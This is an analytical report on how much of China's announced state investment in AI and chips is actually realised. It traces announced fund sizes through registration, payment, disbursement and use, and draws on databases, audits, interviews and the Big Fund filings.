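# How Much Announced State AI Investment Is Real, and How Rivals Should Read It

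## The stages between an announced sum and money spent

In May 2024 China registered the third phase of its national chip fund, the Big Fund, with capital of 344 billion yuan, or about $47.5 billion. Nineteen shareholders have promised to pay in that total, and one of them has ten years to pay its share, according to China Construction Bank's *Announcement on the Investment in China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund*. The fund must then find companies to invest in, and those companies must spend the money to build chip factories.

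Governments now routinely announce sums of this size for artificial intelligence (AI) and the chips it runs on. *China's National AI Fund Signals Strategic Shift from Chip Support* (Zhang, 2025) reports that in February 2025 alone, the city of Beijing announced a 15-year, 100-billion-yuan fund for AI and robotics, and Shenzhen announced one of 10 billion yuan. A rival government that reads such a figure as this year's spending will overestimate what it faces, sometimes by a factor of ten or more, but dismissing the figure as propaganda may be just as wrong. The correct reading depends largely on which stage between announcement and spending the figure describes.

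### From target to working equipment

A fund starts with a target size, the amount its sponsors say they aim to raise. China's national venture capital guidance fund, which backs young technology companies and began operating in December 2025, has a target of 1 trillion yuan. The government is supplying 100 billion yuan of that, according to *China Launches CNY1 Trillion Venture Capital Guidance Fund to Back Hard Technology* (Zhu, 2025), and the sponsors aim to raise the rest.

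Registered capital is the amount investors have formally committed, as recorded in China's public company registry. It is firmer than the target and often smaller. The national venture fund works through three regional funds. China Daily's *Venture capital guidance funds projected to empower tech innovation firms* (2025) values each at over 50 billion yuan. GMT8 Press' *The establishment of three sub-funds of the National Venture Capital Guidance Fund* (2025) lists registered contributions of 29.6, 47.1 and 45.05 billion yuan, about 122 billion in all, though more investors may sign up later. GMT8 Press is a minor outlet, but it took the numbers from Qichacha, a commercial service that republishes registry entries.

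Paid-in capital is the part of the commitment that investors have transferred. The China Internet Investment Fund, which the internet regulator and the finance ministry set up in 2017, planned for 100 billion yuan. Nearly ten years later, it had received 30.1 billion, according to *中网投、中移动链长基金、国智投的 AI 项目投资统计* (2026), from the Chinese trade column 战投观察.

Reporters often confuse paid-in capital with registered capital. Taipei Times (2024) reported that the finance ministry had a 17 percent stake in Big Fund III and "paid-in capital of 60 billion yuan". TechNode's *China's Big Fund registers new chip company with $47.5 billion capital* (2024) gives the exact stake as 17.4419 percent, which is 60 billion yuan of the fund's 344 billion yuan in registered capital. The 60 billion is therefore the ministry's entire subscription, and it is hard to believe that the ministry had paid all of it within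 four days of the fund's registration.

The next stage is disbursement, when money leaves the fund and reaches a company, normally in exchange for shares. China's 60-billion-yuan national AI fund, set up in January 2025, put about 980 million yuan into the model developer DeepSeek, as reported in Caixin's *工信部：600亿元国家AI基金投出一批项目 人工智能企业超6600家* (2026). In October 2026 an industry ministry official said that the fund had backed a batch of high-quality projects, but named neither the companies nor the amounts. After 21 months, 战投观察 could trace about 5.4 billion yuan, less than a tenth of the fund. This is a minimum, because private companies don't have to publish what an investor paid. When the fund buys shares from an earlier investor rather than new shares from the company, the company receives no cash.

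The company then spends some of the money on wages and research, may keep some in the bank, and puts some into capital expenditure, meaning spending on lasting assets such as chips, servers and buildings. Equipment needs a building and a power supply before anyone can install it. Installed equipment may still stand idle, so data centre analysts look at utilisation, the share of computing capacity doing paid or useful work. Fund registries don't cover any of this, so the evidence comes from company accounts and from checking what has been built.

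### The matching stages of a Western budget

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) sets out the stages of American spending in a guide. An authorisation act creates or continues a programme. It may name a sum that Congress could provide later, but it supplies no money for programmes that depend on yearly funding. An appropriation act supplies that money as "budget authority", which lets an agency commit up to a given amount. The agency incurs an obligation when it makes a legally binding commitment, such as signing a contract, and an outlay occurs when it pays. Authority that the agency has not used by a deadline usually lapses, and Congress can cancel it earlier.

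The American and Chinese sequences match only roughly. An authorisation resembles a target size, since both name a sum that somebody else must later provide. An appropriation is closest to registered capital, an obligation to a signed investment agreement, and an outlay to a disbursement. Paid-in capital has no good American counterpart, because an agency does not collect cash from investors before it starts paying recipients. The promises also differ in strength, because a single legislature backs an appropriation, whereas a fund's registered capital depends on many investors, some of whom may run short of money. In both countries, official records end when the money reaches the recipient's bank account, so neither an American outlay nor a Chinese disbursement shows whether a machine is running.

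Comparisons across countries go wrong most easily when they mix these stages. Comparing a Chinese target with an American outlay makes China look far ahead even if the two governments are spending the same amount.

### How a guidance fund works

Most of the large Chinese figures come from guidance funds, which are investment funds that governments start with their own money to draw other investors into industries they favour. *Guiding Opinions of the General Office of the State Council* (2025), issued by the office of China's cabinet, calls them "government investment funds" and defines them as funds that governments at any level establish through their budgets, alone or with outside money, and that use market methods such as buying equity. Rules from January 2026, *关于加强政府投资基金布局规划和投向指导的工作办法（试行）* (2026), separate national funds, which have the State Council's approval and money from the central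 budget, from local funds, which rely on local budgets.

*Understanding Chinese Government Guidance Funds* (Luong, Arnold and Murphy, 2021) describes how these funds are usually set up. A government agency, acting as sponsor, creates the fund, sets the target, provides part of the money, typically 20 to 30 percent, and seeks the rest from outside investors. The fund is commonly a limited partnership, the standard form in private investment worldwide. A general partner chooses the investments and runs the fund day to day, while limited partners contribute capital and take the gains or losses. The general partner may be a professional firm, a state investment company or a body the agency set up. To attract limited partners, some sponsors give up their own interest payments or agree to absorb other investors' losses.

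Many guidance funds are funds of funds, which put money into smaller "sub-funds" that raise more from others and then pick the companies. In January 2026 three Shanghai funds of funds selected 17 sub-funds. The parent funds planned to put in 4.71 billion yuan, and the sub-funds had a combined size of 22.89 billion, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai boosts key industries with new fund investments* (2026). The larger figure therefore includes nearly four yuan from other sources for every yuan from the parent funds. The national venture fund has a national company on top, regional funds below it and a planned 600 sub-funds below those, and money can sit unspent at each layer.

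In Chinese fund documents, "social capital" means any money from outside government budgets, including money from state-owned enterprises and state-run banks, according to a translator's note to the State Council General Office document. Foreign readers tend to take the term to mean private capital. Institutions that the state controls or partly owns supplied more than 80 percent of subscribed capital in Chinese private equity and venture capital as of mid-2024, according to 杨 (2025), in *2025年国办1号文聚焦政府投资基金 擘画行业高质量发展蓝图*. That figure covers the whole market, not just guidance funds, but it suggests that a guidance fund is unlikely to be mostly private. A rival should therefore conclude that a fund's success in raising social capital is weak evidence that private investors believe in it, and that the state's real exposure is larger than the sponsor's own budget line.

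A fund can also have a low paid-in figure and still be working as intended. The State Council General Office tells finance departments to time their contributions to a fund's investment progress so that money does not lie idle, so a fund that has needed only a third of its capital so far should have received only a third. Under the same document, sub-funds should in principle invest directly in projects, which would limit the layering of funds, and managers' fees should generally depend on paid-in capital or the amount invested. A manager whose fee depended on registered size would gain from a larger announced sum. According to 王 (2026), in *从扩规模到提质量*, counties have in principle been barred from setting up new funds since June 2026, so they should announce fewer of them.

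### The chain as a formula

A realisation rate is the share of a sum at one stage that reaches a later stage. The China Internet Investment Fund's rate from target to paid-in capital, for example, is about 30 percent. If every rate in the chain were known, the calculation would be simple:

money in use = (announced sum − double counting) × r₁ × r₂ × r₃ × r₄ × r₅ × r₆

Here r₁ is the share of the target that investors register, r₂ is the share of registered capital that they pay in, and r₃ is the share of paid-in capital that the fund invests in companies. The companies spend a share r₄ of that investment on equipment, install a share r₅ of the equipment, and use a share r₆ of what they install.

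A hypothetical fund has a target of 100 billion yuan, 20 billion of which another fund has already announced. The rates below are also hypothetical.

| Stage | Invented rate | Billion yuan left |
|---|---|---|
| Announced target | | 100 |
| Less double counting | | 80 |
| Registered | 75% | 60 |
| Paid in | 50% | 30 |
| Invested in companies | two-thirds | 20 |
| Spent on equipment | 80% | 16 |
| Installed | 75% | 12 |
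| In use | 50% | 6 |

No stage in the example loses more than half of the money that reaches it, yet only 6 percent of the announced sum ends up as working equipment. Errors in the rates also multiply. An analyst who sets each of the six rates 10 percent too high will get a result 77 percent too high, and most of the real rates are estimates.

Each rate also depends on when it is measured. If investors have paid in half of their commitments after five years of a ten-year schedule, the fund is on time, and treating that 50 percent as permanent would leave out money that is still to come. Money that drops out of the chain can also still serve the state's aims. The 4 billion yuan that the companies in the example did not spend on equipment may have paid engineers. An analyst who wants to know how much support companies received should stop the calculation at disbursement, which is 20 billion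 yuan in the example. The full chain measures only how much equipment the money has put into use.

### How headlines mislead

Announced sums tend to make readers overestimate state spending because they may be spread over many years, count the same money twice, repeat earlier announcements, or include private money that the state only hopes to attract.

The payment period is the easiest to correct for. If Big Fund III's shareholders paid evenly over ten years, they would pay 34.4 billion of the 344 billion yuan each year. They could pay faster, because ten years is only the limit. The national venture fund has ten years to invest and another ten to sell its holdings. Even if it raised the full trillion yuan, it would invest an average of 100 billion a year, of which 10 billion would be the government's initial capital. Scholars as well as journalists overlook the payment period. *Promise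 and Pitfalls of Government Guidance Funds in China* compares the funds' total target capital, 10.18 trillion yuan at the end of 2021, with a single year of American federal research funding.

Double counting means adding two announced sums when one finances the other or when both describe the same money. Big Fund III is the sole limited partner of the national AI fund and supplies 60 billion of its 60.06 billion yuan, as Zhang reported. Adding both funds at face value gives 404 billion yuan, but together they hold commitments of 344 billion. Funds of funds can lead to the same mistake on a larger scale, because a sub-fund's size already includes its parent's contribution.

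The AI fund also shows how one sum can make news repeatedly. Global Times' *China sets up 60 billion yuan investment fund to accelerate AI innovations* (2025) reported its creation in January 2025 and put it at $8.21 billion. Three months later, The Star's *New AI fund in China to pour US$8 billion into early-stage projects* (2025) called the same fund new. In October 2026, after the ministry had mentioned it again, Caixin's English edition ran a headline about China stepping up AI investment with a $9 billion fund. The yuan total had not changed, but the yuan had risen against the dollar, so the fund would have appeared to grow to a reader following the story in dollars. The trillion-yuan venture fund also made headlines more than once, as a plan in March 2025 and at its launch in December. A science ministry official presented it again the following February, in Xinhua's *China ramps up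 financial support for tech innovation* (2026).

Money that the government only hopes to attract inflates that trillion more than anything else. On the day of the launch, Zhu's headline gave the fund as 1 trillion yuan, about $143 billion, while Caixin Global's *China Launches $14 Billion State Fund to Back Strategic Tech Industries* (2025) used the government's own 100 billion yuan. Both headlines were defensible. *China to Invest 1 Trillion Yuan in Robotics and High-Tech Industries* (2025), a press release from the robotics trade body IFR, is harder to defend, because its text says only that the fund "is expected to attract" nearly that amount from local governments and the private sector over 20 years. According to Xinhua's *China unveils national venture capital guidance fund to boost innovation* (2025), the outside investors the government has in mind include local governments and central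 state-owned enterprises as well as private firms. Some of the hoped-for money would therefore be state money, and it belongs in an estimate of state effort once it arrives.

Readers can also underestimate state support, because governments give some of it without announcing a sum. The formula misses this support because it starts with an announced figure. Luong and colleagues found guidance funds working alongside tax and rent exemptions, research incentives and help with recruitment. Some fund managers also use their government contacts to win local benefits for the companies they back. A sponsor's promise to absorb other investors' losses costs nothing when the fund opens but may cost a great deal later. A rival could therefore apply every discount correctly to a fund's headline figure and still end up with less than the companies are getting from the state.

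## Chinese guidance funds: databases, audits and interviews

The best-known estimates of what Chinese guidance funds have raised all come from Zero2IPO, a Beijing research firm that tracks venture capital and private equity. Its database covers far more funds than any audit does, but it includes only what funds and companies have made public. Auditors can examine a fund's books, but they cover only a few dozen or a few hundred funds at a time. Interviews with people who run the funds or invest alongside them cover the fewest cases but give the best evidence on why money fails to arrive.

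### What the database totals measure

According to Zero2IPO data used by Luong and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, China had 1,741 guidance funds in the first quarter of 2020. The funds had raised 4.76 trillion yuan, or 43 percent of their combined target of 11 trillion. To find out why they had fallen so far short of the target, the researchers read hundreds of Chinese documents from 2014 to 2020, including audit reports, newspaper interviews and blogs. They sorted the documents by how closely each reflected the authorities' position, and warned that even an official document could be wrong or incomplete.

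*The Promise and Pitfalls of Government Guidance Funds in China*, by Wei, Ang and Jia, used the same database in 2021 but looked at 1,849 individual funds. Only 480, or 26 percent, had finished raising money and reached their target. More than 61 percent were still raising money, and the rest had some other status, such as liquidated or newly set up. Just 633 funds, or 34 percent, had made at least one investment in a company or sub-fund.

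Both studies describe an earlier market, in which private venture capital still mattered and local governments set up funds almost as they pleased. The newest totals, for the end of 2024, are 2,178 funds with 7.7 trillion yuan of committed capital, according to Zero2IPO's 2025 report, as quoted in Wang's *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*. That count includes public-private partnership funds, which pay for infrastructure. Without them there are 2,023 funds, with 6.44 trillion yuan committed against a target of 10.39 trillion, or 62 percent. Lianhe Ratings, a Chinese credit rating agency, gives the same number of funds and the same committed sum in a commentary on *关于加强政府投资基金布局规划和投向指导的工作办法（试行）*, the January 2026 rules on where funds may invest. Quoting the 7.7 trillion as money for technology therefore overstates the amount by about a fifth, before any other discount.

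| Date | Funds | Target, trillion yuan | Raised or committed, trillion yuan | Share of target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 1,741 | 11 | 4.76 raised | 43% |
| End of 2021 | 1,849 | 10.18 | no total | |
| End of 2024, without infrastructure partnerships | 2,023 | 10.39 | 6.44 committed | 62% |
| End of 2024, all funds | 2,178 | no total | 7.7 committed | |

Realisation may have risen by 19 points in under five years, but the two percentages don't establish this, because "raised" and "committed" may mean different things. Wang explains that the 2024 sum is the total registered capital of the funds' legal entities. Luong and colleagues do not define "raised". In their Chinese abstract, Wei and colleagues describe realised capital as 已到位 ("in place"), which normally means the money has arrived. A fund with a target of 100 million yuan, commitments of 60 million and payments of 40 million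 would have a realisation rate of 40 percent if an analyst counted money in place, and 60 percent if the analyst counted commitments.

However, Caixin's *Four Things to Know About China's $670 Billion Government Guidance Funds* (2020), also using Zero2IPO data, put the funds' total value at nearly 4.7 trillion yuan at the end of 2019 and described it as a war chest "on paper". If the 2020 figure was also a sum of commitments, the comparison is fairer than it looks.

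The set of funds also changed. Between early 2020 and the end of 2021, the number of funds in the database rose by 108, while their combined target fell by 0.8 trillion yuan. Adding funds cannot lower the total, so either Zero2IPO removed some funds or revised its definitions, or governments cut some targets. Any of these changes can increase the percentage of the target raised, even if funds raise no new money. For example, if Zero2IPO had deleted defunct funds that had raised only 0.1 trillion yuan of a combined 1 trillion yuan target from the 2020 list, the rate would have risen from 43 to 47 percent.

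Even if accurate, the 62 percent measures only the first step, from target to registered capital. Neither Wang nor Lianhe Ratings gives a national total for paid-in capital. If investors had paid half of what they promised, which is only a guess, the funds would hold 31 percent of the target.

### Counting funds and counting money

Funds had raised 43 percent of their targets, and 34 percent of funds had invested. The product of these figures, about 15 percent, is not a valid estimate of how much announced money had reached companies, because 43 percent is a share of money, 34 percent is a share of funds, and the funds differ enormously in size.

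Guidance funds vary so much in size that a group's share of the funds can differ widely from its share of the money. Luong and colleagues found that national funds were typically several times larger than local ones. In the first half of 2019, guidance funds for venture capital made up 31.3 percent of all guidance funds but only 8 percent of the total target. The first phase of the Big Fund, the national chip fund, had a target of 120 billion yuan and raised about 139 billion. The 2021 database counts it as one fund, although its target equalled that of 22 average funds in the database. Shares of active funds and invested money can differ in the same way. If one fund of 91 billion yuan had invested everything and nine funds of 1 billion yuan each had invested nothing, 10 percent of the funds would be active but 91 percent of the money would be invested.

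The data can also overstate how active the funds are. Wei and colleagues classify a fund as active once it has made one investment, however small. A fund with 10 billion yuan that has invested only 50 million therefore counts as active.

Wei and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that Zero2IPO may not cover all funds or all their investments, and that some entries lack a founding date or an investment amount. A fund that bought shares in a private company without announcing it would look idle, as would a parent fund whose sub-fund appeared in the records under another name. The 34 percent is therefore best read as the share of funds with an investment that outsiders could find.

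### What the auditors found

The audits suggest that far fewer funds were idle than the database indicates. China's National Audit Office checked 36 guidance funds in 11 provinces and reported in 2018 that six of them, or 17 percent, had never invested in anything. The database puts the share at 66 percent. Wei and colleagues conclude that the true position was even worse than the audit suggested. But the auditors could see the accounts, and a database that misses investments would produce this kind of difference. If two-thirds of all funds had been idle, a random sample of 36 would almost never have contained only six idle ones. The sample was probably not random, though. Luong and colleagues describe it as provincial venture capital funds, which may be better run than those of small cities. The database figure is also several years later, after many more local funds had opened. The share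 of funds that had made no investments by 2021 probably lay between the two figures, so a rival that relied on the database alone would have been too dismissive of the funds.

An earlier audit, for 2016, covered 235 funds in 16 provinces. English-language sources report its main finding differently. According to Wei and colleagues, private investors had supplied only 15 percent of the capital raised. Luong and colleagues translate the same finding as "only 15% of funds in place actually raised social capital", which suggests that 85 percent of the funds had no outside investors. The word "funds" can mean either the investment vehicles or the money in them, and "in place" fits money better. On that reading, outside investors supplied 15 percent of the money, whereas sponsors usually plan for 70 to 80 percent. The private share was even smaller if the auditors, like most Chinese officials,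 counted state-owned enterprises as social capital. When Shandong province audited four of its own funds in 2018, it found that the government and provincial state enterprises had supplied 80.52 percent of the contributions.

Local governments have also closed inactive funds. Wei and colleagues report that in 2021 Shenzhen ended 19 inactive sub-funds and took back the 5.72 billion yuan it had committed to them. Beijing also closed some of its sub-funds. Some of Shenzhen's 5.72 billion may never have left the city's account, but an analyst adding up commitments would have counted all of it until the city cancelled it. Shenzhen is among the richest and most technically advanced cities in China, so poorer places probably have proportionally more money committed to inactive funds.

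Money that leaves a fund doesn't always go into the industry named in the announcement. Shandong's auditors reported in 2016 that guidance funds there had put nearly 2 billion yuan into uses such as entrusted loans (loans a company makes to a borrower through a bank) and asset management products. In Kaihua, a county in Zhejiang, a fund manager spent about 91 million yuan on shares in companies already traded over the counter. Auditors in Dalian examined 15 projects backed by a sub-fund. Eleven had fallen short of expectations, and eight were in court when the fund tried to withdraw. Luong and colleagues collected all three cases.

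They also describe "debt disguised as equity". A fund buys shares in a company, and a side agreement obliges the company to buy them back at a fixed price on a fixed date. The deal is recorded as an investment but is really a loan. Lianhe Ratings still listed the practice among the funds' problems in January 2026. The rules issued that month forbid it where it would create hidden local government debt, according to Dagong, another rating agency. The state support in such a deal is only the difference between its terms and those of a commercial loan, plus the chance that the company never repays.

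The National Audit Office's more recent work covers the funds much less, and its annual report to the legislature, 审计署's *国务院关于2024年度中央预算执行和其他财政收支的审计工作报告* (2025), contains only one finding about them. By the end of 2024 the finance ministry had failed to collect 492 million yuan of principal that sub-funds of a national technology fund should have returned since April 2022. This money had been paid out, so the case is not evidence either way about idle commitments. Having so few findings is weak evidence of improvement, because the auditors concentrated that year on matters such as tax collection, flood defences, pensions and farmland.

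They did find idle money in other channels of state funding for industry. Recipients had diverted or left idle 4.83 billion of the 11.5 billion yuan approved for nine central state enterprises over two years. One enterprise inflated and patched together projects to claim 800 million yuan, then put all of it into financial products. Seven provinces had falsely reported 46.4 billion yuan of spending from local government bonds, and one county in Fujian had uploaded two fake vouchers to cover 115 million yuan it had not spent. Official records of disbursement can therefore be wrong, so an analyst who has traced an announced sum to "spent" should still look for what the money was supposed to buy.

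### Why the money falls short

Wei and colleagues interviewed five people in Beijing between February and August 2022: executives of one venture capital firm and two private equity firms, a deputy director of a government-affiliated think tank, and a technology entrepreneur. Wang spent a few weeks in China talking to private investors, former employees of state enterprises, financial advisers and start-up staff. Neither group included a serving local official, so the evidence below about officials' motives comes mostly from people who do business with them.

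Local leaders in China usually change posts every three to five years, and they compete for promotion. Announcing a large fund in an industry that Beijing favours lets a leader show enthusiasm immediately, but raising the money and investing it takes longer than most leaders stay. Their successors get no credit for finishing it. One private equity executive told Wei and colleagues that new leaders tend to neglect the old fund and open one of their own. If that is common, the combined target includes funds that nobody in office still wants.

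Many of the targets also assumed funding that later became unavailable. Before 2018, local governments borrowed heavily for their funds from shadow banks (lenders outside ordinary bank regulation). The research head of the consultancy ChinaVenture told Caixin that some governments boasted 20 billion yuan of public money could bring in 500 billion. Rules that took effect in April 2018 ended most of this borrowing. The private equity executive said that after the change, firms running guidance funds could no longer borrow from state-owned banks on the strength of the local government's name. Some governments could not even pay their own share. Luong and colleagues quote a fund manager who told the China Economic Times in 2018 that a 10-billion-yuan contract had collapsed because the government could not pay.

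Good partners are scarce, as they would be in any country, because leading venture capital firms can raise money without help and gain little from a guidance fund. Matrix Partners China manages more than 50 billion yuan, an executive told Wei and colleagues, while most guidance funds offer seed money in the millions of dollars and expect the partner to raise two to three times the government's contribution. Weaker firms accept these terms because they need the government's money, but they are also the least able to raise the rest, so the sponsor ends up with a partner that is likely to miss the fundraising target.

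Local reinvestment rules make this worse. They require a sub-fund, or the companies it backs, to invest a set share or multiple of the money in the sponsor's own area. According to Luong and colleagues, a consultant who reviewed more than 60 local funds in 2017 found that many required 50 percent and some required 40 percent, down from about 70 percent a few years before. The rule is harmless in Shenzhen, but in a city with few technology companies, managers can't find enough places to invest the money. Luong and colleagues quote a market research firm as saying that some regions set up AI funds despite having few AI companies, and that managers there then backed projects of borderline eligibility. One western province had several funds for biotechnology and pharmaceuticals alone.

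Officials also fear blame. If a state-backed fund loses money on a start-up, investigators may treat this as a loss of state assets and look for corruption. Rhodium Group's *The Mountain is High, the Lead Investor is Far Away* (2024) describes officials who think of an equity stake as a loan and expect the principal back. Wei and colleagues, drawing on their private equity interviewee, write that local governments "like to brag about the target size" and then hold back from large investments. But the same fear can also help a fund raise money. A former senior official quoted by Luong and colleagues explained that state enterprises like to invest in guidance funds because they can say they were following policy if the money disappears, whereas they would have to answer for money lost by an independent firm. Fear of blame should therefore raise the share of a target that state investors register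 and lower the share that the fund then invests.

When a fund does invest, it often keeps the right to get its money back. Under a buy-back clause, a company must repurchase the investor's shares with interest if it misses a goal, such as a deadline for listing on a stock exchange. Wang reports that more than 80 percent of Chinese venture and private equity deals contain such a clause, and that the founder is personally liable in about two-thirds of cases. These figures cover the whole market, but Rhodium Group found that state-backed investors are more likely than others to use buy-back clauses. Guidance from the Supreme People's Court gives investors six months to exercise the right once they have it, which pushes them to demand repayment quickly. Some founders would rather not take the money. Those who do may have to return it within a few years, so a yuan invested under these terms supports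 a company less than a yuan of ordinary equity, although funds record both the same way.

### Coast, interior and the Guizhou fund

All of these problems are milder on the coast. Wei and colleagues found that funds in eastern and central China reached their targets more often than those in the west and the north-east, the old industrial region that did worst. Their private equity interviewee said that governments in coastal provinces such as Zhejiang, Jiangsu and Fujian could mobilise up to 70 percent of a fund's target, while some northern governments put in at most 10 percent and left the manager to raise the rest. These are one person's estimates, but they suggest that a rival should check how much of the target the sponsor is supplying and heavily discount a fund if the share is only a tenth.

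Of the funds that had made at least one investment, 52 percent were in the east. But the east has more funds overall, so one can't tell from this share alone whether an eastern fund is more likely to invest than a western one.

Wei and colleagues' detailed case study is of Guizhou, a poor inland province. In January 2016 the government of Guiyang, the provincial capital, worked with the China Insurance Investment Fund to set up the Big Data Industry Fund. The insurance fund was to supply 20 to 30 billion yuan in the first two years, and the sponsors expected the new fund to attract 100 to 150 billion. Guizhou had cheap electricity, a mild climate that lowers cooling costs, and an ambitious provincial leader, Chen Min'er, whom many saw as a protégé of Xi Jinping. The central government approved the country's first experimental zone for big data there, and the province added tax deductions,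 free office space and recruitment bonuses.

Chen left for another post in July 2017, about eighteen months after the fund opened. Wei and colleagues found no press coverage of substantial investments by the fund after that, and the database listed none of any size by 2021. They blame his departure and the lack of suitable local companies. Their interviewee thought that Guizhou's mostly low-end manufacturers had little use for big data services, so few start-ups emerged to sell them.

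According to contemporary reports, the insurance fund contributed tens of billions of yuan. The contribution may have been only a promise, the money may have sat idle, or the database may have missed what the fund bought. Even so, Tencent, Alibaba, Huawei and Apple all store data in Guizhou, attracted by power prices and official favours. A foreign analyst who expected the fund to invest nothing would have been right, as far as anyone can tell, but wrong to expect no data centres. The province gained little beyond the data centres themselves, since most belong to firms based on the coast and serve customers elsewhere.

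### Young funds and staged payment

Some of these low figures are normal for a healthy young fund, because investors usually pay in stages as the fund finds companies to back. A fund still raising money after two years has not failed. 深圳市审计局's *深圳市2024年度本级预算执行和其他财政收支审计工作报告* (2025), an audit report from Shenzhen, shows that one city's funds can be at very different stages at the same time. The first batch of its industry funds, which includes one for electric vehicles, was investing. The second had completed registration, and the third, for industries such as drones and other low-altitude flight, had only started to choose managers. Counting only the batches that were investing would have made Shenzhen look two-thirds idle, when the city was partway through a programme.

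Early judgments of guidance funds have been wrong before. In January 2016 the China Times, a business newspaper under state supervision, ran a headline about 40 billion yuan of "sleeping" venture funds that had spent little more than 1 billion. The headline probably referred to the National Emerging Industry Venture Capital Guidance Fund, which was about a year old and had a target of 40 billion yuan. The state investment company that manages one of the fund's main sub-funds later made more than 200 investments, and three of the companies it backed went public in 2020, according to Wei and colleagues.

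The funds' youth only partly explains the 2021 data. The boom in new funds peaked in 2016, when governments set up more than 400 with targets of 2.99 trillion yuan, equal to 29 percent of the combined target at the end of 2021. By then those funds were about five years old. Caixin reported that a guidance fund was supposed to sell its stake in a venture capital firm after five years, so a fund still looking for investors at that age is behind the normal schedule. Shenzhen evidently took this view of the 19 sub-funds it closed.

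So the defence is strong for money that investors have promised but not yet paid, and much weaker for targets that nobody has promised to meet. Records of how much funds had registered, received and invested at each age would separate the two, but the published totals mix funds founded last month with funds founded in 2010. Until such records are available, a rival should give a new fund time before discounting its target, and should assume that most of the money still missing from a target after more than five years will never arrive.

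### What the January 2025 rules changed

Beijing's diagnosis of the funds is close to the researchers'. In January 2025, the General Office of the State Council issued guiding opinions that address most of the causes of the funds' problems. County governments need approval from a higher level to open a fund. A government should not, in principle, run two funds for the same industry, and nobody may set up a fund to lure companies from elsewhere. Evaluators should judge a fund over its whole life and not punish a loss on one project or in one year. The document also encourages exempting managers from liability if they did their work properly.

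The document is stricter about borrowing than about local reinvestment. Local governments may not finance their contributions through illegal debt or force state enterprises and banks to contribute, but they are only "encouraged" to lower or drop their local reinvestment ratios. They are also told to keep making the contributions they owe to existing funds, so a rival should not assume that old commitments have lapsed because Beijing has become stricter about new ones.

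These rules should mean fewer vanity funds and so fewer empty targets, which raises the realisation rate. But they also ban borrowed and forced contributions, two of the ways local governments used to fill their funds, which lowers it. Whichever effect is larger, the headline figures should become smaller and more reliable if local governments obey.

In January 2026 the planning ministry added a scoring system for funds, according to Lianhe Ratings. A fund earns three points if its agreements contain no local reinvestment requirement, and none if they require more than 1.5 times the fund's contribution. It earns another three if it doesn't require companies to move their registered address. To earn the full five points for social capital, it must get at least half of its paid-in capital from that source. Paid-in capital is a better measure than the target because officials can't increase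 it just by announcing a larger figure. But three points is little when whole categories carry weights of 60 and 30 percent, and a fund can earn the five points for social capital with money from state enterprises. In June 2026 the State Council's office went further and told provinces to merge existing funds that overlap, according to Dagong.

It is harder to know whether officials have become more willing to take risks, and the scoring system does not protect them from corruption investigators. Rhodium Group was already sceptical in June 2024, when Beijing made a similar promise to stop judging venture funds mainly by whether they preserved state capital. It expected officials to keep fearing corruption inquiries even after the rules changed.

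There is no national figure on results for 2025 or 2026 to compare with the 62 percent. Wang looked for one and found that more recent figures were hard to locate and confirm. Partial evidence suggests that commitments have grown, but there is little evidence of what happens to them afterwards. In the first quarter of 2025, investors in Chinese private equity and venture funds committed 567.4 billion yuan, 78 percent more than a year earlier, in 11 percent fewer transactions, according to TMTPost's *China's Private Equity Market Sees Strategic Shift*. The average commitment doubled to about 356 million yuan. These figures cover the whole market, not just guidance funds, and a few very large funds can skew a single quarter. The three regional arms of the national venture capital guidance fund had signed more than 25 deals by the time Wang wrote in 2026, but the deals' total value is not public.

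Shenzhen still set a round-number target two months after the January 2025 rules. 深圳市地方金融管理局's *深圳市促进风投创投高质量发展行动方案（2025－2026）* (2025) aims for a "trillion-yuan" group of industry funds by the end of 2026. The city's auditors found that only the first of its three batches was investing that August. Shenzhen can probably meet more of such a target than most cities, but the trillion yuan is an aim and belongs at the top of the chain.

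If more of the announced money is now arriving, most of it is coming from the state. Rhodium Group estimates that government-led funds and state enterprises provided 78 percent of fund capital in 2023. *How Beijing became China’s biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (Chen, 2026) cites data from Zerone, which counts differently and finds that state-affiliated investors' share of committed private-equity capital rose from just under 79 percent in 2021 to above 90 percent in 2025. The funds were meant to use a little public money to attract a lot of private money, and by that measure they are further from their goal than they were in 2021. For a rival government, however, the shift means that a commitment made today may be more likely to turn into cash than one made in 2016, because Beijing can tell state investors, but not private ones, to pay. This holds only as long as the provinces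 and state enterprises behind the commitment can afford it.

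## China's national chip and AI funds: company filings and project records

The central government's funds should be easier to check than thousands of local ones, because there are only a handful and many of the companies they invest in are publicly listed and must publish the terms. Outsiders can trace some of these deals to the exact number of shares. But the filings cover individual deals, not a fund's total spending, so it is easier to find out what Big Fund III offered for a stake in one equipment maker than how much of its 344 billion yuan it has spent.

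### Big Fund I and the case against a standard discount

The first Big Fund raised 138.7 billion yuan, or 116 percent of its target. An analyst using the guidance funds' 2020 average of 43 percent would have expected about 52 billion. The fund also invested quickly. It opened in September 2014 (Ping Securities, *国家大基金三期正式注册成立*, 2024) and finished investing in May 2018 (Huanqiu, *官宣!国家大基金三期成立*, 2024). If it invested nearly everything it raised, it spent about 38 billion yuan a year.

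The fund had advantages that a county fund lacks. The central government sponsored it, and it put most of its money into companies that already led their part of the chip industry, so it didn't have to search for places to invest. One well-connected fund can't establish a rate for later funds, but it shows that applying a single discount to all Chinese funds would produce large errors.

Even this completed fund has two published sizes. Its registered capital was 98.7 billion yuan, 40 billion less than it raised, although registered capital is usually the larger figure. The other 40 billion probably came in a form that registered capital excludes, such as preferred shares.

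Big Fund III's size relative to its predecessors depends on the measure used. *注册资本3440亿元!国家大基金三期来了,目标对准“卡脖子”环节* (倪) compares registered capital and reports that the third fund is larger than the first two combined. The difference is 41 billion yuan. *China is ‘doubling down’ on local chip development* (Lim, 2024) uses the money raised, which makes the third fund about equal to the first two combined. A reader who saw only the registered capital comparison would overestimate how much Beijing was speeding up.

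Huanqiu also credits Big Fund I with drawing in more than 500 billion yuan from local funds and private equity, and Big Fund II with nearly 600 billion from other investors. Those sums are several times what the two funds raised themselves. Some of the local money must appear in the national totals for guidance funds, so adding those totals to Huanqiu's figures would count it twice. It is unclear how much of this money would have gone into chips without the Big Funds.

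### What shareholders have promised to Big Funds II and III

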